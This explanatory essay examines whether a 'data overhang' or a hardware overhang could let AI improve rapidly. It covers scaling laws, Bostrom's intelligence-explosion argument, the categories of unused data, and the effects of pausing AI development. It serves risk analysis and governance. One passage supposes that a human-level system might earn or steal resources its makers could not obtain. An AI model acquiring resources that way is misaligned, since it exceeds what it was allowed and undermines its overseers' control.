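# Data overhang, and whether limits on training data and internet access would slow a rapidly improving AI

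## How data, computing power and algorithms make an AI system more capable

A data overhang is a stock of existing human knowledge that an AI system has not yet learned from but could absorb quickly once it became able to. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about how fast AI could improve. A system that has yet to learn from much of the world's writing might improve a great deal in a short time. If it has already learned most of what people have written, a shortage of new data might hold it back, and people might be able to slow it further by withholding data. Both possibilities depend on how data improves a system's abilities, how much computing power that takes, and what better algorithms change.

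### Tokens, parameters and training

Today's leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split a web collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, so each token averaged about 0.7 of a word. The model's parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns input into a prediction. Training adjusts these numbers, which store whatever the model learns.

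Training begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is simply the next token. This is a large part of why the internet has been so useful to AI developers. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published nearly all of its training method in *K2-Horizon* (2026), pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The K2 Team's models learned partly from synthetic data, which is text produced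 by other AI models, and the team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but may still get tasks wrong, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and the training program changes the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. The K2 Team did this in sandboxes (closed-off computers where a model can run programs), with search engines, and with simulated users. The training data are the model's own attempts, so their supply depends on computing power and on tasks that can be checked reliably, and much less on how much people have written.

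### What it costs to read and to learn

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process each token and about 6N to train on it.

The forward pass takes about 2N operations per token because each of the model's N parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how the error depends on each parameter. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for generating code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes two sets of results, one for the parameters and one for the inputs to each layer. This adds 4N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations in all.

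Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small routing component picks a few sub-networks to process the token. The computation required depends on the number of active parameters, while the amount the model can store depends on the total, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion operations, or 10^25. The same calculation for the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 23 billion active parameters, gives about 2 × 10^24.

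Both rules leave out the computation needed to compare each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their models processed only about a thousand tokens at a time. DeepSeek's models accept up to a million tokens, and the rules underestimate the computation needed for texts that long.

### Diminishing returns

More data and more parameters both help, but each addition helps less than the one before. The best-known formula for this comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens:

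L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts text. (It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better.) The other terms are:

- E, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training changes that.
- A/N^a, the penalty for having only N parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
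- B/D^b, the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. It shrinks as the data grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, and the exponents a and b at 0.34 and 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a plot and found that the published curve did not fit them, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their own fit has E at 1.82, A at 482, B at 2085, and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Researchers have since proposed formulas that predict better. The one in *Skaling* (2026) had about half the error of the 2022 form on one set of models, within the range of sizes used for fitting. The 2022 formula is therefore useful for showing the general way loss falls as models and datasets grow, but it should not be used to forecast the loss of a 2026 model.

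Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. In the corrected formula, Chinchilla's penalty for size is 0.082, its penalty for data is 0.075, and its predicted loss is 1.97. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.017, and doubling it again would lower it by only another 0.013. Even unlimited data would not bring the loss below 1.90, because the penalty for size would remain.

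These small differences in loss can matter a lot in use. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and it took nearly as much computing power to train as Chinchilla. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, only 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla beat it by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. One cannot tell from the loss which abilities a model will have.

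Gopher was too large for its training data because developers at the time followed a different estimate. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. A little over two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found through better experiments that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Their work also produced a popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, since each token processed in use takes another 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters. DeepSeek trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter.

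Better algorithms can change the formula's constants, which describe one kind of model trained in one way. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find methods that raise the exponents. In a recent example of a better design, the K2 Team's mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters nearly matched an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same data, with one-seventh of the active parameters. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

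### Intelligence explosions and Bostrom's equation

So far people have done most of the work of finding better algorithms, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. This could create a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

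Such a loop could run through hardware, with AI designing better chips, but factories take years to build. A software intelligence explosion would avoid that delay. Forethought defines it by holding hardware constant and asking whether progress in software alone could keep accelerating. Software here means nearly everything except the machines, including the design of the model, the training method, and the techniques for obtaining good data. Data could therefore improve during a software intelligence explosion, since the AI systems might produce more of it or choose it better. But Chan and colleagues list limits on data among the frictions that could slow the loop, along with limits on computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, slow processes such as long training runs, and discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Estimates of how strong the feedback would be are still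 very uncertain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the question as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people, or the system itself, put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, progress continues at the same rate. If optimization power doubles but recalcitrance quadruples, progress slows to half its original rate.

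The equation is true by definition, so the dispute is over how optimization power and recalcitrance would change. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise steeply after what he calls the crossover, the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. A technology can help its makers and still be very far from that point. In an example from the reading-group guide, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time and reach their next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom considers recalcitrance separately for algorithms, hardware and "content". He suggests that it might be very low for content because so much human writing already exists for a capable system to read (he calls this a content overhang).

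### When a scarce input becomes a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs brings little further progress. A scarce input is a bottleneck only if other inputs cannot make up for the shortage. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

The table shows how AI progress would change under four invented rules for combining data and computing power if computing power rose while data stayed fixed. It assumes that progress depends only on these two inputs and that all three quantities start at 1.

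| Rule | Compute 1 | Compute 10 | Compute 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes (average of the two) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Partial substitutes (square root of their product) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Complements (2 divided by the sum of 1/compute and 1/data) | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Strict complements (the smaller of the two) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the square-root rule, progress takes more computing power when data is fixed, but any level of progress is still possible with enough of it. If data and computing power are complements, progress can never pass 2, however much computing power one adds. Doubling the data would raise that limit to 4. Data is a bottleneck only when the two are complements, although it is equally scarce in both cases.

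In pretraining, computing power and data look more like complements. In the scaling formula, a larger model reduces only the penalty for size, not the penalty for data. Kaplan and colleagues also found diminishing returns when they increased either model size or data and held the other fixed. But these results apply to a fixed kind of text and a fixed training method. Developers can also use computing power to produce synthetic data or do reinforcement learning, and to the extent that this works, computing power substitutes for data.

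### Training text, library and place to act

"Access to the internet" can mean different things for an AI system. In pretraining, the internet is a source of text, and the developer needs only a saved copy. Each training pass through that copy takes 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the model. The model keeps what it learns in those parameters, even without an internet connection.

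A finished model can also look things up on the internet while it works. Reading a page takes 2N operations per token and does not change the parameters, so the model has to read the page again for the next task unless someone saves notes for it. Three such readings take as much computation as training on the page once. The benefit can be large. On Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the developer reports that this 2026 model scored 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, without tools and 56.0% with them. The tools were general ones, so search probably does not account for the whole gain.

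Finally, an AI system can use the internet to take actions, such as running a program on a remote machine, writing to someone, or trying a website's functions, and observe the results. A developer who can score those results can use them for reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2* (2025), an earlier model in the same series, was trained partly through interaction with real and synthetic environments. This kind of experience can include information that nobody has written down, but a system can gather it only as fast as the outside world responds.

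Whether an AI system would run short of data, and whether people could withhold that data, depend on whether it comes from training text, online reference material or the system's own experience. The stock of existing text is finite, and a model can use it up. The system could still look things up after that, but only what someone has already published. Experience has no fixed stock, but it is limited by time, computing power and the ability to tell success from failure. Cutting the system's internet connection would stop it from looking things up or acting online, but would not remove text that its developer had already saved. Keeping a text out of training would not stop the system from looking it up later if it was still online and could find a copy.

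## Data overhang: existing knowledge that a system has not yet learned

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, computers could extract facts from text but could not understand a book. One of his examples was TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. He asked readers to imagine a distant successor that read as fast as TextRunner but understood text as well as a ten-year-old.

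This system would think faster than an adult and remember more, but it would know much less. Bostrom supposes that these differences might roughly cancel out, making it about as good as a person at solving problems in general. It would then start reading, and within a few weeks it would have mastered everything in the Library of Congress. Bostrom calls the resulting system at least weakly superintelligent, because it would know far more than any human and still think much faster.

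### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises:

1. People have recorded a very large amount of useful knowledge.
2. An AI system reaches roughly human-level ability without having absorbed most of it, either because it had no access to the material or because it could not yet understand it.
3. The system reads far faster than people do and has enough memory to keep what it reads.
4. A system that knows more can solve more problems, even if its way of thinking stays the same.

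If all four premises are true, the system's ability rises steeply soon after it reaches human level, even if its algorithms are hard to improve. Bostrom writes only that there "may be" a content overhang, and he makes the steep rise conditional on the second premise.

The premise about reading speed is the safest. The 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used come to about 23 trillion words, at 0.7 words per token. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about half a million years to read them. Memory also matters because, as Bostrom points out, a reader who soon forgets what they have read gains little from a whole library. A language model needs enough parameters to retain what it learns.

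Another objection to the premise that knowledge brings ability came from a participant in an online reading group on the book, who argued that fast reading gives only theoretical knowledge and that people learn most from practice and its setbacks. This limits how far reading could take a system, but the gain could still be large. A system could become much better at law or programming from books even if it could not become a surgeon that way.

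The most doubtful premise is the second, that a system would reach human level with most of the world's writing still unread.

### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, the researcher who led the reading group in 2014, asked how this could come about. A system would probably learn to read gradually, through a series of less intelligent versions that each read a little better than the last. Those versions would have been reading the internet all along, so by the time one matched a person, it would already have read most of it. Grace applied the same reasoning to any resource that a weaker system could exploit, and said she would be surprised if such resources were still untouched when AI reached human level.

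She also pointed out that an overhang is a one-off gain. Suppose a system's ability grows by 10% a month, and reading the internet doubles it at once. The doubling brings forward about seven months of progress. After that, growth returns to 10% a month, unless the more capable system also does AI research faster. This exception matters because one large gain might carry a system past Bostrom's crossover. Any lasting acceleration would then come from the system's research, and the overhang would only have started it sooner.

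In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace outlined the chapter in ten steps. The content overhang supports only one of them, the claim that recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level. Grace thought that without the overhangs, the case for a rapid rise to superintelligence would have to depend on a huge increase in optimization power. She found the chapter too vague about how large that increase would be and how close the crossover was.

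The gain also shrinks as a system reads more. By the corrected scaling formula, if a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters had read only 1% of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, training on the other 99% would lower its loss by 0.33. If it had already read half, training on the other half would lower its loss by only 0.02. Both figures assume that the unread text resembles the text already read. A model might learn much more from an archive on a subject missing from its training data than the archive's size suggests.

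### The replies

One participant in the discussion suggested that an overhang might survive until human level if weaker systems cannot read at all. If understanding text takes an algorithm quite unlike its predecessors, the ability might arrive suddenly, with the whole internet still unread. The same participant acknowledged that the overhang cannot explain why the ability would arrive suddenly. It could make a breakthrough more powerful, because the new algorithm would have plenty to learn from at once, but someone would have to make the breakthrough first.

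The same participant suggested that a human-level system could earn or steal resources that its makers could not get. The participant added that this would matter for a few people working in a basement, but not for a government-funded project. The leading AI developers today are much more like the government-funded project. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that their spending on data from outside suppliers has risen to billions of dollars a year. The suggestion is still somewhat relevant to small developers, and to data whose owners will not sell at any price.

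Another participant thought that the order of events hardly mattered. If a system already has speed, hardware and knowledge, and lacks only human-quality thinking, its overall ability will be well above human level once it thinks as well as a person. This is a good point, but it changes the argument, because better thinking now arrives last, after the knowledge. Whether ability jumps would then depend on how suddenly the thinking improves.

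### Language models read first

Bostrom thought that reading at TextRunner's speed with a ten-year-old's understanding was probably an "AI-complete" problem, meaning one as hard as building human-level AI. Developers got around this by training language models to predict the next token of web text, which a model can start doing without understanding the text. Any understanding it gains comes from the training. The suggestion that weaker systems might be unable to use text at all was therefore wrong.

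Other abilities came later. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained on web pages and released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds on software tasks, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in 2025.

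*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long. Going from two seconds to 12 hours takes about 14 doublings, or about one every six months over seven years. METR, which runs these tests, published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

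Models already trained on a large part of the web went on to improve enormously. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because developers also added reinforcement learning and kept enlarging both the models and their training sets. DeepSeek used about 24 times as many tokens in 2026 as Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla in 2022. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that a shortage of good internet text did hold progress back in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

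Bostrom was right that the internet held a great deal that an AI system could learn from, and in 2014 this was arguably a real data overhang. But Grace was right about the order of events. Developers began using up the overhang long before any system was near human level, and they did so over several years, as they built larger models and paid for longer training runs.

Bostrom imagined a system that lacked knowledge but could gain it quickly by reading. Today's models have already read more than anyone could in a lifetime, and they have other weaknesses. Forethought expects that when AI systems first match human researchers at AI research, they will be ahead in knowledge, speed and the number of copies that can work at once. They will probably be behind in sample efficiency (how little data they need to learn a skill) and in applying what they have learned to new situations. More text of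 the same kind would probably do little to fix either weakness.

### Four conditions for an overhang

The web as a whole no longer fits Bostrom's picture, but some bodies of data still might. A stock of data is an overhang for a particular system if it meets all of these conditions:

- **The data exists.** Someone has already recorded it in a form that a machine could process.
- **It is obtainable.** The developer or the system can get a copy, whether by downloading it, buying it or making an agreement with its owner.
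- **It is unused.** The system has not yet learned what the data could teach it.
- **It can become usable quickly.** Once some obstacle is gone, the system could learn from the data in weeks or months with the computing power available.

A system may not have learned existing knowledge because it cannot yet understand the data or because it has no access to it. Bostrom's argument covers both cases, but the timing of the gain differs. A system that cannot yet understand the data might become able to as it approaches human level, which is when Bostrom expects a jump. If the system lacks only access, the gain could come whenever someone licenses the data, however capable the system is by then.

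How much a system would gain from this data depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. Forethought distinguishes data quantity (more data of a familiar kind), quality (data that shows more skilled work) and coverage (data on skills missing from the training set). A small dataset that covers something new could be worth more than a huge stock of ordinary web pages, which may add only quantity.

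Some of the knowledge that AI systems lack does not meet the first condition, because nobody has recorded it. Transformer quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, as saying that much of what AI research requires is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. A better learning algorithm could not extract that knowledge from existing records. Someone would first have to write it down or run the studies, which takes time.

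The other cases are less clear-cut. The table applies the conditions to AI models as they stood in late 2026.

| Data | Exists | Obtainable | Unused | Quickly usable | Overhang? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video of people doing things | Yes | In part | Probably most of it | Not with current methods | Not yet, but potentially a large one |
| Paywalled text | Yes | Yes, if the owner sells | In part | Yes | Yes, of unknown size |
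| Private records | Yes | Only if the owner agrees | Mostly | Depends on the records | Only where owners agree |
| Text read but poorly learned | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | In part |
| Papers published after training | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Facts yes, skills less so | Yes, but a small one |

### Video

Video comes closest to what Bostrom described, a large stock of recorded human activity that AI systems cannot yet make full use of. It could broaden what training data covers as well as add to the amount, because people often show things in videos that they would never write down, such as how hard to press on a tool.

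Learning from video takes a lot of compute, though. If a model represents each second of video with 300 tokens, an hour takes about 1.1 million tokens, while a transcript of an hour's speech at 150 words a minute takes about 13,000. A training run on 33 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's, could cover about 30 million hours of video if it used only video. Transcripts capture what people say with less than one-eightieth as many tokens, so the unused part of video is mostly the part that takes the most compute to process.

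Recordings of experts at work would be costly, and Transformer reports that they would probably also be too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. In one example, every employee of the chipmaker TSMC would wear a camera and narrate the job. Reed expects that it would take months of recording to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use the data. Using existing video would avoid the time spent recording, but most of it lacks expert narration, and developers would still have to work out how to learn from it.

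A better learning algorithm could change this quickly. Forethought expects that AI systems doing AI research would eventually design a learner that needs no more examples than a person does and can learn from equally messy data. Existing video would then meet the last condition, and computing power would be the main limit. Learning from that video would produce the sudden gain in ability that the reading group discussed in 2014. The gain would again depend on an algorithmic discovery, so it would not support Bostrom's claim that a system could improve sharply while its algorithms stayed the same.

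### Paywalled and private records

In principle, paywalled books and journal articles are easy to add to training data. They are text, so current models can already learn from them, and a developer who buys an archive can use it in the next training run. The leading developers have data budgets in the billions and can afford most of what is for sale, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they have already bought. Whatever they have not bought is an overhang, which they can eliminate one contract at a time, regardless of how intelligent their models are.

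Private records, such as companies' files, are harder to judge. Developers have probably trained on few of them, but would need each owner's permission to use the rest. Records also tend to preserve results and leave out the work that produced them. Forethought gives the example of a financial model in a spreadsheet. A bank's archive might contain thousands of finished spreadsheets without showing an AI how an expert builds one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations, which suggests that existing files were not enough.

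### Text that models have read but learned poorly

A model may be unable to use information from a text it trained on. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts that a model had never stored from facts that it had stored but could not recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected about 4.5 million answers.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct. They counted it as known only if the model could also do without the passage and get each of four questions, two of them in reverse, right more than half the time. A model might be able to say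 where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail the reverse question of which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The leading models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. They had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of the rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Larger models stored more facts but were not always better at recalling them.

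When a model reasoned before answering, it recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that it had stored but could not recall directly. If those rates apply to the leading models, they would still be unable to recall about 9% to 20% of all the facts tested, despite having stored them.

Models have already stored most of these facts, so further training on the same page might add little. Calderon and colleagues expect more from methods that help models use what they have stored. The available gain is therefore mostly an overhang of stored knowledge, and only a small part is a data overhang in the strict sense. Models can already get some of this gain by thinking for longer.

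The result may not apply to all text. Developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, so models may have stored far less from an obscure manual or a page that appeared only once. It is also easier to test whether a model can recall a fact than whether it has learned a skill. A person can often learn a method from one good textbook, while a model may need many worked examples. A better learner could therefore get more from text that current models have already trained on, which would mean that this text is still partly unused.

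### Papers published after training ended

Every model has a date after which it has seen no new text, so it has not learned from papers published since then. Most of those papers are obtainable, and training on them would take little computation. A million new papers at 15,000 tokens each would come to 15 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of DeepSeek's training data, and training on them once would take the same small fraction of the computation. A model with internet access can also look a paper up instead of training on it.

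Forethought points out that today's models mastered the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to programmers' questions and working programs, rather than from the paper that introduced it. A technique that appeared last month has no such literature. A model could read the paper and report its results correctly, but would probably be much worse at applying the technique than at applying an old one.

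Unlike the old web, this overhang does not run out. It grows a little each day until the developer trains a new model, then starts growing again. Its size depends mainly on how much people have published since the last model's cutoff, so shorter gaps between models leave less to learn.

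## How data overhang differs from hardware overhang

An AI system can also improve quickly if there is plenty of computing power it does not yet use. A hardware overhang exists when there is already more computing hardware than new AI software needs, so people can scale the software up immediately. People use the term both when spare machines let a new system run as many copies and when machines accumulate while a pause holds back the training of larger models.

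### Spare hardware for running copies

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described hardware overhang in 2012, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They supposed that computing power would keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for human-level AI proved very hard to find. By the time someone found them, cheap computing power would be so abundant that people could copy the new AI until AIs outnumbered humans. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes a similar argument Bostrom made in 2014, that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

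Language models have some overhang of this kind because training takes far more hardware than running. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and that the model could run on about eight. By that estimate, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies. The reader added that the mismatch grows with size, because a model three times as large takes about three times as much computation to run but about nine times as much to train, since developers also enlarge the training data.

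The rules of 6N operations per token for training and 2N for running give another way to estimate the number of copies. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same chips could process up to 30 trillion tokens. A copy running continuously at 50 tokens per second processes about 390 million tokens in that time, so the chips could run about 77,000 copies. The real number would be lower, since chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Even so, the developer of the first system that could do a researcher's job could put thousands of copies to work almost immediately.

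Grace's objection to the content overhang also applies to hardware overhang. If hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will already have bought a lot of it, partly to make up for poor software. This is mostly what happened. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, writes that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Since the start of 2022, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold. The overhang was more in factory capacity than in idle chips, so it took years to use.

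Little of that slack remains. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that electricity was usually the tightest limit on how fast AI companies could add computing power in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production is now becoming the tightest. Staff at several leading developers told the journalist Reed Albergotti that they worried they had not spent enough on computing power (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026). But a shortage of chips does not remove the gap between training and running, because a developer with no spare chips could still stop training and use the same machines to run copies.

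### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Hardware overhang comes up in debates about whether to pause AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the concern that a pause might slow the search for better algorithms very slightly, but chips would keep getting cheaper. Once the pause ended, developers could train much larger models for the same money, and AI ability might jump. A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gave the example of a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power as before the pause.

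Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what would follow a pause. In one, developers catch up with where they would have been without it. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Suppose the largest training run normally triples in size every year, and a pause lasts two years. If developers catch up at once, their first run after the pause is nine times as large as their last one before it. If they only resume at the old rate, runs triple each year and every later model arrives two years late.

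Stein-Perlman expects the truth to be somewhere in between, and gives several reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better for a developer who had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and user data, and a pause would interrupt all of these. If governments end a pause by raising the limit gradually, developers never get to use all the extra hardware at once.

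In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where an outside event stopped progress and better inputs then drove unusually rapid growth. The land speed record came closest, and Heninger found no other good example. Progress on the record stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and over the next two years the record rose very quickly, though not quite to its old trend.

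One reason may be that governments rarely lift a ban completely. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed, they had to follow strict guidelines. Heninger also expects a ban to drive away investors and talented people, who might be slow to return. AI developers are among the main buyers of GPUs, so a pause in AI would probably slow the improvement of the chips.

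A reader replied to AI Impacts that AI might be different, because its bottleneck may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not AI development pauses. This reply has become weaker since 2023. According to CNAS, five technology companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, and a pause that frightened investors would stop much of that. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against pausing for this reason, expecting that a pause would end the investment boom and leave only the slow, long-run improvement in chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argues that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input, but that a real pause would hold back several.

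These objections are weaker when a pause is designed to let hardware keep growing. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to pause software progress from about 2030 but would keep adding computing power, partly because the extra computing power could help make AI safer. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson (2026) calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

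Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would make it 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times. An intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and perhaps a day if it collapsed in 2040. Better software would also accumulate. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, so a country that broke the deal could start using every banned technique at once.

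One reader objected that some steps take a fixed time. Extra chips will not speed up an experiment that needs a week to give a result. This objection makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but it does much less to remove Davidson's worry, because an explosion that took two months instead of a year would still leave governments very little time to react. Davidson explains in Forethought's newsletter that the extra hardware would do the most harm if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion altogether. Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly, but is not sure it would be safer.

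A narrow pause may cause little delay. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and considers that estimate slightly too low. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not observation, but it fits the catch-up account fairly well. A jump after a pause is most plausible when the pause limits only training, chipmaking and research continue, and the limit ends suddenly. A broad ban that also drove away investors would probably leave much less hardware available for catching up.

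Unused data would also accumulate during a pause, since people would keep publishing, but it would grow far more slowly than computing power. Even if the world's stock of useful text grew by 10% a year, it would be only a third larger after three years. Under Plan A, computing power would grow a hundredfold in the same time.

### How the two resources behave

Two developers can train on the same book at the same time, but they cannot both use all of the same chip. While chips are in short supply, each one a company buys leaves fewer for its rivals, so a lead in hardware is relatively easy to hold. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the United States' AI computing power at about nine times China's. A lead in data lasts only until someone else gets a copy. Secrecy or an exclusive contract can keep an archive from competitors, but training on the archive doesn't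 use it up, so anyone who obtains it later can train on it too.

Hardware is also easier to reuse than data. When a training run ends, the chips can do other work at full speed, but the model has already gained most of what it could from the data. It usually learns less from a second pass over the same text than from the first. The developer can train a new model on that text, but the new model will mostly learn what the previous one did.

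A developer can put spare hardware to use quickly by running copies of an existing model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take up 1.6 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 21 minutes. A data center with suitable chips could then run a copy. Using hardware left over from a pause to build a larger model takes longer, because the developer must first train it. New data also takes longer to exploit, because the developer must obtain it, prepare it and then train a model on it.

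Returns diminish for both resources, but the rates are hard to compare because the data estimate concerns how well a model predicts text, while the hardware estimate concerns how fast research goes. In the 2022 scaling formula, each tenfold increase in data removes a little under half of the remaining data penalty, so each increase helps about half as much as the last. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in hardware multiplies the speed of an intelligence explosion by the same factor of five. At some point, though, experiments that take a fixed amount of time would make extra hardware less useful. Spare hardware, like unread text, is also a one-off gain. Once a developer is using all its chips, its computing power can grow only as fast as it can get new ones.

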